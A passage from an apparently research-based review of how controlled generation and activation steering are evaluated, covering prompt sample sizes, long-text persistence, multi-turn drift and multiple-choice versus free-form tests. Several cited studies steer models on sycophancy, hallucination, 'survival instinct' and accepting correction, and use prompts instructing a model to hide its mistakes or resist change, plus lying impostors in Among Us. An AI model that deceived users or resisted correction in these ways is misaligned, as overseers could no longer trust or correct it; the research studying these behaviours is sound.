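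When Zheng and colleagues used only the training comments to set the strength of the penalty, no method improved significantly on the ordinary classifier. When they used some labelled GPT-3 text from the test prompts instead, one version's average loss on the template set fell from 1.02 to 0.69, so its probabilities were less badly wrong. But its F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, well within the variation between training runs.

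The explanation of the problem is therefore more convincing than the proposed solution. The experiment tested only the classifiers, not complete controllers, but a classifier that guides a controller in another way has the same weakness. The results also suggest that it helps to have labelled text from the prompts users will write.

### What fifteen openings can show

A small set of prompts adds uncertainty that the number of generated texts can disguise. In the human evaluation of PPLM, the 73.7 per cent success on sentiment rests on 90 texts from 15 openings. If the 90 texts were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

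1.96 · √(0.737 × 0.263 / 90) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points either way. But texts from one opening are not independent. If "The potato" is hard to continue with enthusiasm, all six of its texts are more likely to fail.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two texts from the same opening, and m the number of texts per opening. The variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 6 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so the 90 texts carry as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin is about 14 points, so a true success rate from about 60 to 88 per cent would fit the result.

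Generating more text from the same openings narrows the margin very little. Even with unlimited continuations, 15 openings would leave a margin of 12 points, while one text from each of 90 openings would bring it down to 9. The 58-point gap between DExperts' two scores, however, cannot be due to chance, because it comes from thousands of prompts. Even if all 25 continuations of a prompt always succeeded or failed together, the margin on the score of 36.42 would be below 2 points.

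Comparisons between two controllers are more precise when both use the same prompts, because a difficult prompt lowers both scores. But the formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those that matter, and researchers usually choose them by hand. Adding more prompts of one kind doesn't make the sample random. *A Comparative Study* used PPLM's 35 prompts, 5,000 neutral ones and more than 2,000 from two other datasets, but no set of opposed prompts.

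### Rewording and changed context

Real users also phrase the same request in different ways. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for instructions that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". They started from 541 existing test prompts and had a language model write nine variants of each. Three reworded the prompt, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail such as the number of words.

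GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, followed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts. It followed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4 per cent of cases, and all ten versions in 78.4 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share fell from 61.6 per cent on the originals to 27.9 per cent on all ten versions.

These falls don't mean that the variants were harder, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1 per cent of the time, it would have passed all ten in 66 per cent of cases. It did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The result still matters for control on request, because a user who sees one wording work has less reason to trust the next than the 95.9 per cent suggests. Newer models may do better, and following a word limit is different from keeping a tone. Dong and colleagues did have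 a program check each answer, which avoided errors by an automatic judge.

Context can also change in the middle of a conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) controlled how strongly a chatbot sought a personal relationship with the user. As a check, simulated users asked partway through for a different style, such as acting more like a tool. The average score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale with strong steering vectors, but dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points with a written instruction instead.

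That is a large advantage for steering, but some of the gap may come from the models, because the study steered a Llama model and prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whether the stability is desirable depends on who is supposed to have control. It suits an experimenter who wants every participant to get the same treatment, but it would frustrate a user who had asked for the change.

Enough context can overwhelm steering too. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, a vector that pushed against a persona only delayed it. With many examples of the persona in the prompt, the model nearly always gave answers that matched it, at every steering strength tested. The change was abrupt, and a few more examples near the tipping point could reverse the usual answer. A controller that passes a test with short, isolated prompts may therefore fail later in a conversation, at the same control strength,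 once the earlier messages favor the opposite behavior strongly enough.

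## Whether control lasts beyond the first sentences

A product description or a customer-service chat can run to thousands of tokens, and a controller that works at the opening can still fail later in ways that a 20-token sample is too short to reveal. The attribute may fade as the text goes on, or disappear when the user changes the subject. It may also persist while the text becomes incoherent, because the controller keeps intervening and the model continues from its own distorted output.

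### What a 20-token cut does to the score

Short samples are also harder to judge, even when no cut-off word sets off the classifier. Welbl and colleagues warned that 20 tokens can give too little context to decide whether a text is toxic. They grouped their unmodified model's continuations by length and compared Perspective's scores with human ratings in each group. After toxic prompts, the scores and ratings agreed poorly on continuations under 50 words and better on longer ones. After non-toxic prompts, agreement was about the same at every length.

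Longer samples improved the scoring mainly where the prompt was already toxic, probably because raters had to decide whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity, which is hard to judge from a few words after an insult. The shortest group included samples of up to 50 words, so these figures don't measure how bad agreement is at 20 tokens.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a controller keeps the attribute in 97 per cent of 20-token spans. A 1,000-token answer has 50 such spans, and if each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all 50 keep the attribute is

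0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

If 97 per cent of short samples succeed, about four in five long answers would then contain at least one failure. For 95 per cent of long answers to have none, each span would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent. Supporting a rate that high would take about 3,000 short samples without a failure.

The judge would also have to be more accurate than most judges are. If it wrongly rejected 2 per cent of good spans, and its errors were independent, it would approve all 50 spans in only 36 per cent of flawless answers.

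The spans are probably not independent, however, because the model reads each one before writing the next. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, models followed early instructions at least as well in longer tasks as in shorter ones. The likely reason given is that the models could imitate earlier answers in the conversation history that already followed the instruction. The experimenters had checked those answers, so the result doesn't show what happens after a model's own mistakes.

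*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found a similar carry-over in activation steering. Steering only at the start, sometimes at a single token, often produced much of the effect of steering throughout the text. The experiments did not show whether this happens because the model's internal state stays changed or because the steered words influence what follows.

Slips can also come in clusters. Let c be the chance that a slip in one span is followed by a slip in the next. If 97 per cent of spans are still good overall, the chance of a new slip after a good span must be

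a = 0.03 · (1 − c) / 0.97

and the chance that all 50 spans are good is 0.97 · (1 − a)⁴⁹.

| Chance that a slip is followed by another | Long answers with no slip |
|---|---|
| 3% (independent spans) | 22% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% (the whole answer succeeds or fails) | 97% |

A 20-token test would give 97 per cent in every row. Differences between prompts have a similar effect. If nine in ten prompts had a slip rate of 0.5 per cent per span and the rest had a rate of 25.5 per cent, the average would still be 3 per cent, but 70 per cent of long answers would contain no slips.

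Control can also weaken as the text goes on, which lowers the share of answers that keep the attribute throughout. If success fell evenly from 97 per cent in the first span to 93 per cent in the last, and the spans were independent, that share would be only 8 per cent.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a coding agent that had to follow an instruction in every function it wrote, and found signs that compliance weakened as it wrote more functions and that omissions clustered. The odds of compliance fell by an average of about 5.6 per cent with each further function, though not steadily. One omission made others likely, but the agent still complied 55 per cent of the time after the first.

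These figures matter most for attributes such as toxicity, where a single slip spoils the whole text.

### Control in texts of up to 512 tokens

Few studies of controlled generation have measured how success changes with length. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this for methods that put a prefix, such as "Very positive:", before the text. They note that earlier tests of such methods mostly used 20 to 50 tokens. They gave PPLM's prompts to a mid-sized GPT-2, generated 100 continuations for each sentiment prompt, and scored the results with classifiers.

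Air-Decoding, the strongest prefix method tested, compares the predictions of models given different prefixes and uses the comparison to reweight the main model's predictions, much as GeDi does. Contrastive Prefixes trains the prefixes for opposing attributes together, while the simplest method adds one prefix. FreeCtrl, which uses no prefix, served as a comparison. The table shows control success by length in tokens.

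| Task and method | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Air-Decoding | 96.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| Sentiment, FreeCtrl | 94.8% | 94.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Topic, Air-Decoding | 96.2% | 92.1% | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Topic, FreeCtrl | 74.4% | 68.1% | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Topic, Contrastive Prefixes | 88.7% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 69.2% |
| Topic, simple prefix | 70.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% | 70.3% |

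Even these falls understate the change, because the classifier gives each text a single label. Yang and colleagues split Air-Decoding's 512-token sentiment texts in half. The classifier assigned the requested sentiment to 92.5 per cent of the first halves and 74.9 per cent of the second halves, but to 89.1 per cent of the whole texts. So by its labels, at most 74.9 per cent of the texts had the requested sentiment in both halves.

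The 74.9 per cent score may overstate how often the second halves kept the sentiment, because a two-label classifier gives about 50 per cent even on text with no clear sentiment. If the classifier was right about every second half that kept the sentiment and guessed on the rest, only about half kept it. Starting mid-text is unlikely to explain the low score, since the second halves of 256-token texts scored 91.8 per cent.

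Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. These weights add up to one. If every position gets the same weight on average, a prefix of k tokens in a sequence of l tokens gets

k / l

If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, a three-token prefix used with a ten-token prompt would receive 9 per cent of it after 20 new tokens and 0.6 per cent after 500. Real attention is uneven, but the prefix's measured share followed a roughly similar curve.

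To counter the decline, they add α · log(l/k) to the prefix's attention scores before the softmax, where α sets the size of the correction. They gave the prompt a similar boost in Air-Decoding, whose sentiment score rose by 5.2 points at 512 tokens and 1.6 points at 64. The larger gain at 512 doesn't necessarily confirm the explanation, because there was less room to improve at 64. The correction removed 48 per cent of the failures at 512 tokens and 41 per cent at 64, so it may simply strengthen control at every length. It also raised perplexity at 512 tokens from about 22 to 34.

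Fading attention to a prefix can't explain FreeCtrl's falling topic score either. A text may drift off topic simply because each new sentence can change the subject.

FreeCtrl's rising sentiment score is the best evidence here that control doesn't have to fade. But its text was far more repetitive than Air-Decoding's, with a distinct-2 score of 0.15 at 512 tokens, compared with 0.42. Repeating a favourable phrase would keep the classifier's score high.

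Longer outputs can be even harder to control. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet a special requirement. Most models followed the requirements in texts of 5 to 50 sections. In the 500-section texts, 100 sections had a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200.

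### Instructions in long conversations

Research on conversations has mostly tested written instructions. In an early experiment from 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the model drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suggested that the original instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, which resembles Yang and colleagues' explanation.

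In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They took style and format instructions, such as "All responses must be snarky", from real chats and gave each simulated user a series of everyday questions. Every turn brought a new task, so the test shows whether an attribute appears again when the user asks something else.

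When the user gave one instruction at the start, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26 per cent between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38 per cent when the user gave three instructions at the start, and by 63 per cent when the user added them one at a time. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, fell by up to 12 per cent with one instruction. Stronger models released since may lose less accuracy.

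Replacing the old instruction with a new one restored accuracy to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start. So the length of the conversation alone did not prevent the models from following instructions.

Two features of the test could have exaggerated the decline, though neither can explain all of it. The judge wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of answers that followed their instruction, but this would lower scores on the first turn as well as the last. When a conversation became too long for a model's memory, the program dropped the oldest text, which could include the instruction. But accuracy still fell by 27 per cent in a version that mixed additions and replacements, where the active instructions were never more than 15 turns old.

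The rate of drift varies with the model and the subject. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked the personality of 23 models through long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that coding conversations were generally stable and that drift was most common in those about philosophy and therapy. The findings are compatible because *The Assistant Axis* measured a direction in the activations of three models, while *ContextEcho* found drift concentrated in the models' tone and how they describe themselves.

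Drift can level off while the instruction still has some effect. It did so in the rewriting and customer-service tasks of *Drift No More?* (2025), where reminding the model of its goal also reduced the drift. A controller could still be useful if drift settles at an acceptable level, but a test has to run long enough to find that level.

### Steering over many turns

Activation steering avoids one weakness of a written instruction because the program can add the vector again at every token. But adding it constantly can damage the text. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured both how well control lasted and how much the text suffered in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B.

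They steered towards five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, and ran 30 conversations per method with up to 300 tokens per reply. A language model judged whether each reply contained the concept and whether it was fluent. Their method, CCS, starts from the average activation for a concept and filters out directions that mostly reflect variation in other concepts. The table compares it with CAA, a standard method that uses the difference between two average activations, and with a written instruction. Each cell gives the share of replies in the first three turns and in the last three.

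| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Written instruction | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No control | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

CAA's replies turned into repetitive loops, but someone who checked only for the concept would conclude that CAA was completely stable. The written instruction left the text fluent, though the concept disappeared from more of the replies.

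Xenos and colleagues chose every method's settings based on the first reply. That may be unfair to CAA, since weaker steering might have lasted longer, but it shows what can happen when someone tunes a controller on short samples and then uses it in a conversation.

CCS is good evidence that steering can keep a concept in the replies for 20 turns. Steering's final lead over the written instruction is less certain, because nine percentage points is about eight of 90 replies. The judge also checked whether replies were relevant to the question only on the first turn, so later replies that ignored the question and talked fluently about islands would have scored perfectly.

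Damage other than repetition can also build up. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered reasoning models to skip needless checking by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. At full strength on hard problems, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts. Vitenko counted doubts by searching for English words such as "Wait", so the count missed any doubts expressed in Chinese.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured repetition in conversations of 5 and 10 turns. It counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both figures tend to rise in long conversations with or without steering, so the paper also reported them for unsteered models.

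We can learn little from these tests about whether steering lasts when the subject changes. The follow-up questions in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues all depended on the earlier conversation. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) used 112 conversations of 20 turns, but made each one by feeding the model a single user message one sentence at a time.

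Some recent steering studies don't test conversations. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make Qwen3-4B favour long-term thinking. When the model had to choose between a short-term and a long-term completion, their best setting multiplied the odds of the long-term one by about 3.4. Open-ended answers also shifted from dealing with immediate problems to planning strategy. They call their evidence that steering works "suggestive", report that quality suffered at high strength, and leave conversations to future work. That limited claim is reasonable for a study mainly about where a model represents time, but a forced choice can't show whether the preference would last through a full plan.

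### Whether longer tests would pick a different winner

Short samples may be enough for choosing between controllers if all the controllers get worse together as the text gets longer. Welbl and colleagues' detoxification experiments give this some support. They repeated their automatic evaluation with up to 100 tokens and complete sentences, and described the overall results as similar. On toxic prompts, 60 of the 66 pairs among their 12 settings kept the same order, four reversed, and two were tied at one of the lengths.

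This supports claims that one method reduces toxicity much more than another, at least up to 100 tokens, but not estimates of how much a method helps, or even conclusions about whether a combination helps at all. The table gives the toxicity probability on toxic prompts.

| Method | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.24 |
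| Strictest data filter with PPLM | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Adding PPLM to the filter seemed to help slightly at 20 tokens, but it made the result clearly worse in the longer samples. The longer samples also left out unfinished sentences, so better scoring may explain part of the change.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, ranked 11 models in the same order on conversations of up to six turns and on those of seven to eleven. But the longer group had only 38 conversations, and the test compared ordinary models rather than controllers.

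Rankings are less stable at 512 tokens. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Air-Decoding led FreeCtrl on sentiment by one point at 64 tokens but trailed it by nine at 512. Toxicity mostly stayed flat as texts got longer, but it rose steeply for two methods on the model Pythia 12B. With Palette, which combines predictions made under different prompts, the average Perspective score rose from 0.22 at 64 tokens to 0.39 at 384. DATG, which adjusts the model's word choices during generation, scored 0.20 at 64 tokens, compared with 0.44 for a simple "Very nontoxic:" prefix. At 512 tokens, both scored 0.43, and DATG's distinct-2 had fallen to 0.02, so much of its text was repetition.

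## From scored answer choices to free-form answers

Many tests of activation steering use a continuation of just one token. The model reads a question followed by two answers, A and B, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the two letters with and without the steering vector. This is quick and needs no judge, because the experimenter already knows which letter stands for the behaviour. But it leaves out almost everything that happens when a model writes its own answer.

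*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes multiple choice as the most common way to evaluate steering. Recent practice is mixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses multiple-choice tasks for both its steering goals and its checks of general ability, while *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls free-form answers scored by a language model "the standard setting".

### How the one-token test works

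CAA (contrastive activation addition), which Xenos and colleagues tested in conversations, can build its vector from multiple-choice questions. In one about short-sightedness, the user can take a quiz now for one dollar or wait a week and take it for two. The procedure that Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) follow in *Sweep Less, Steer More* is typical:

1. Append the letter of the short-sighted answer to the question, run the model, and record its activations at the letter. Do the same with the other letter.
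2. Average the difference over a few hundred questions to get the steering vector.
3. Steer the model on a new question that stops just before the answer letter, and read the logits of A and B.

A common score is the probability of the letter that shows the behaviour, computed with a softmax over only the logits of the two answer letters. If the logit of the short-sighted answer is one point below the other, its score is 27 per cent. A vector that puts it one point above the other raises the score to 73 per cent.

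This score ignores every token except the two letters. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* defends this because A and B consistently had the two highest logits, and once an answer begins with one of them, the rest usually agrees with it. That is a good reason to trust the letter as a guide to the rest of a multiple-choice answer, but it doesn't show what the model would write if the prompt didn't list the options.

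### What a reliable test would need

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat to authorise a change that would make it speak more formally. A system prompt instructed the model never to let users change it, while a CAA vector steered it towards accepting correction. With "yes" and "no" listed as choices, the model authorised the change. Without the list, but with the same vector at the same strength, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Each result is a single sampled answer, so the pair shows that the two formats can disagree but not how often.

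Pres and colleagues propose four requirements for evaluating steering:

- Test free-form answers, in contexts like those where people will use the steered model.
- Take account of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, not just the text it happened to produce.
- Use a measure that allows comparison between behaviours. Counting words such as "bride" works for steering towards weddings, but there is no such word list for factual accuracy.
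- Compare the result with the unsteered model, particularly where that model doesn't already show the behaviour.

Another of their examples shows why the requirement about probabilities matters. They steered the model towards short-sightedness and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The answer began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the", and the model continued with "latter", choosing to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "immediate" had the same probability as "latter", 0.39, and the combined probability of "immediate", "shorter" and "short" was 0.55, so another random draw could easily have given the opposite answer.

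Pres and colleagues avoid random draws in their own test. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and they measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. Ideally, the vector makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The vector for short-sightedness made both less likely, but it affected the far-sighted continuations more, so a score that only compared the two would have counted this as a success.

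They admit two limits to scoring by likelihood. The measure doesn't fully capture the next-token distribution, so it can miss cases where only the most likely token shows the behaviour. GPT-4's continuations may also be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, so the test only partly meets the requirement to use free-form answers. A vector could make GPT-4's honest answer more likely while Llama 2 still writes something else.

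### The same vectors in both formats

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published CAA vectors for three behaviours on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In multiple choice, they measured how far each vector moved the log-likelihood towards the answer showing the behaviour. They then asked the models open questions, allowed up to 100 tokens per answer, and had three language models score the behaviour from 0 to 10. Following the published protocol, they steered twice as strongly in free answers as in multiple choice.

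The table shows the change from the unsteered model. The two formats use different scales, so the sizes can't be compared across them.

| Behaviour | Choices, 7B | Choices, 13B | Free answers, 7B | Free answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +0.29 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.36 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.74 | +0.49 |

Averaged over both models, the reported effect in free answers was +1.60 for hallucination and +1.11 for sycophancy, and both intervals exclude zero. For refusal it was −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The refusal vector was as effective as the hallucination vector on the scored answer choices, but it had no detectable effect on the free answers.

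The sycophancy vector, by contrast, failed in multiple choice but made free-form answers more sycophantic, clearly so in the smaller model. Anyone who used the one-token test as a quick screen would have discarded a vector that worked.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) makes a similar comparison with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength for each behaviour on one set of multiple-choice questions, limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on other tasks, and then tested the same settings on new questions. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the original questions and 12.4 on the new ones, so the effect was almost unchanged within the multiple-choice format.

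To test free-form answers, Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour. Each model answered every prompt three times, once steered away from the behaviour, once unsteered and once steered towards it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which condition each came from.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
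| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal reduced refusals, but steering towards it did not increase them. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered.

Some free answers were also still running after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a one-token test cannot detect. This affected 12 of the 288 sets of three answers. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when Raj steered it away from refusal and five when he steered it towards hallucination. Raj removed these sets before scoring, so the averages leave out some of the worst breakdowns.

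Gao and colleagues found a clear effect on hallucination in the 13-billion-parameter model. Their interval for the 7-billion-parameter model, which Raj also tested, runs from −0.65 to 1.24, so the two studies may not actually disagree about hallucination. Both found that steering could increase sycophancy in free answers, and neither found that it could increase refusal.

### Does the vector encode the answer letter?

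A vector built from answer letters might only make one letter more likely. Gao and colleagues tested this on NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They built every vector with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector that points from taboo to expected could promote either the idea "expected" or the letter C.

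To tell these apart, they kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", a vector tied to the meaning should shift the model towards A, while one tied to the letter should still shift it towards C. The table shows the average shift across four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same size.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
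|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

An ordinary test uses only the assignment in the top row, where the two explanations predict the same result. Under every other assignment, the vector's effect followed the letter more than the meaning. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that most directly affects the letters' logits. That part made up 15 per cent of the vector's squared length but kept 96 per cent of the letter effect.

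This doesn't always happen. In a larger version of the experiment, which also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On SC101, a set of judgements about everyday actions, the four models did the same on average. The choice of layer may explain part of that difference, because the SC101 tests steered three of the four models at earlier layers, and on NormBank the letter outweighed the meaning only in later ones.

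A preference for a letter cannot explain the missing refusals, however. When Gao and colleagues tested the published hallucination and refusal vectors with A and B swapped, the effect was 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size, so these vectors followed the meaning of the answers. This is probably because question sets of this kind put the behaviour under A and B equally often, as Hundia and colleagues describe for five of them, so any preference for a letter cancels out in the average. Balancing the letters also helped on NormBank, where vectors averaged over all six letter assignments followed the letter less in all four models, and in two of them followed the meaning more than the letter.

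### Does the first token settle the rest?

The opening of a free-form answer often commits the model to very little, unlike the letter in a multiple-choice answer. In Raj's example, someone asks Llama 3.1 how to avoid paying taxes. The model, steered away from refusal, began "I can't provide information on that" and then listed several ways to reduce a tax bill. A test that stopped after the first few words would have recorded a refusal. Raj picked this example for its contrast, so it may not be typical.

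A direct test would begin the steered model's free-form answer with either a refusal or an offer of help, then count how often the model switches from one to the other. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Raj ran such a test, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap arises after the opening.

The effect of a vector also depends on when steering begins. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama-3.3-70B, using a system prompt that told the model to hide its mistakes. Without steering, the model's honesty score was 24 out of 100, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. A fixed vector raised the score to 75 when applied to both the prompt and the answer, but only to 38 when applied to the answer alone.

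Gao and colleagues and Raj both steered only from the start of the answer, which may have weakened the effect on free text. But the comparison comes from a case in which the prompt contained an instruction to do the opposite, so steering the prompt may have helped mainly by weakening that instruction. The difference may be smaller for an ordinary question.

### Does the judge measure something else?

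The formats could also give different results because the panel of judges misreads the free-form answers. To check this, Gao and colleagues had two people score 180 answers, spread evenly over the behaviours, models and strengths. Neither person knew the model, the strength or the automatic score. Their scores differed by three points or more in 17 cases, which one of the researchers, also blinded, decided. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.927 with the final human scores, about the same as the 0.930 between the two people.

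Agreement was weaker for refusal, at 0.881, with a rank correlation of only 0.649. But none of the three judges found an increase in refusal, so misreading probably doesn't explain the gap in this study.

One judge, GPT-5.1, recorded an average change in refusal of 0.00 with an interval of zero width, so it gave practically every steered answer the same score as its unsteered counterpart. This would happen if the models already refused nearly all the requests, leaving no room for an increase, or if they complied with nearly all of them and the vector was too weak to change that. The choice of prompts could therefore explain part of the gap even if the judges made no mistakes.

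Raj did not compare the judge's scores with human ones, so his results don't rule out this explanation, especially for hallucination. Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge may then score as hallucination. Steering in either direction may also disturb the model and cause more factual mistakes. Either effect could raise the hallucination score whether the vector is added or subtracted. Raj used random vectors of matching size as a control in multiple choice, and using the same control on free-form answers would help show whether the rise is specific to the hallucination vector.

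Raj's other results suggest that the format of the questions matters more than their subject. The hallucination vectors were built without TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, yet they moved answers to its two-choice questions as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction.

### When steering works in free answers

Several studies have steered free text successfully, usually with vectors built from free text, so the refusal and hallucination results don't show that steering works only on answer letters.

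*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions and built new vectors from complete answers. The kind of vector that CAA uses ranked first on most behaviours and second on the rest, much as it had in multiple choice. The main score was the gap between answers steered in opposite directions, which can hide a one-sided effect. In Raj's data, refusal would score 0.26 on this measure even though steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal. However, the paper reports similar results for the raw scores.

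Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours in both formats and built separate vectors for each format. For free text, they prompted the model to show the behaviour or its opposite, removed the prompt, and averaged the activations over each full response. They accepted a setting only if at least 29 of 32 answers passed a fluency check. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B without steering and at the best layer. The choices column shows the share of answers that show the behaviour, and the free-answer column shows a judge's score rescaled from 0 to 1.

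| Behaviour | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 0.34 → 0.92 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Accepting correction | 0.32 → 0.90 | 0.38 → 0.99 |
| Hallucination | 0.28 → 0.66 | 0.15 → 0.86 |
| Survival instinct | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.39 → 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.89 |

Four of the five behaviours responded strongly to steering in free text. Survival instinct barely changed, although steering it had worked well on the answer choices, so building the vector from free answers doesn't guarantee that steering will work in free text. How the vector is built also matters. When Hundia and colleagues used only the last token of each response, the best score for hallucination fell from 0.86 to 0.48.

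These results make it plausible that the failures in free text come from a mismatch between how the vectors were built and how they were tested. They don't prove it, because the experiments also differ in their models, prompts and judges. Settling the question would require testing vectors from both sources on the same open questions.

The strongest evidence for steering in free text comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, first released in April 2026. It built steering vectors from the model's own full answers, which were honest or deceptive in one experiment and compassionate or dismissive in the other. A language model scored the behaviour and the coherence of the text separately, so a high honesty score could not hide incoherent text. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for Llama-3.3-70B.

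| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for the good behaviour | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Prompt asks for the bad behaviour | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, push to a target value | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, push in proportion to need | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The last two methods steer a token only if its activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary between the two behaviours. All three recovered at least half of the lost honesty and more than four fifths of the lost compassion, with coherence at 87 or above. The researchers used scores on the test prompts to choose the layer and strength, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

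The honesty vector also worked in a test that didn't depend on a judge's opinion. In a version of the game *Among Us*, language models play crewmates and impostors, and the impostors lie to avoid discovery. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent with one selective method and to 80 per cent with the other. The vector also raised scores on a separate honesty benchmark, from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 and 75.5 per cent, which suggests that the impostors didn't lose more often only because they played worse.

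Success in one kind of free text doesn't guarantee success in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that transfer between tasks depended on how naturally the trait fitted the new task. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering personality traits changed open-ended answers little. The paper suggests that the situation in the prompt, such as a customer with a complaint, may have overridden the vector, or that personality shows only faintly in such answers. The researchers inspected these answers without scoring them, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

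Methods for predicting whether steering has worked may not transfer to free-form answers either. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether each steered answer showed the behaviour. In multiple choice, the predictions were almost always right for short-sightedness, accepting correction and hallucination. In free-form answers, their accuracy varied widely with the behaviour, the model and how the researchers built the steering vector.

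## What control does to the rest of the text

Someone who asks for a more cheerful product description still wants one with the right price and measurements. Control is selective if it changes the requested attribute and leaves the rest of the text as it would have been without the controller. The uncontrolled model makes mistakes too, so only mistakes beyond those count against the controller.

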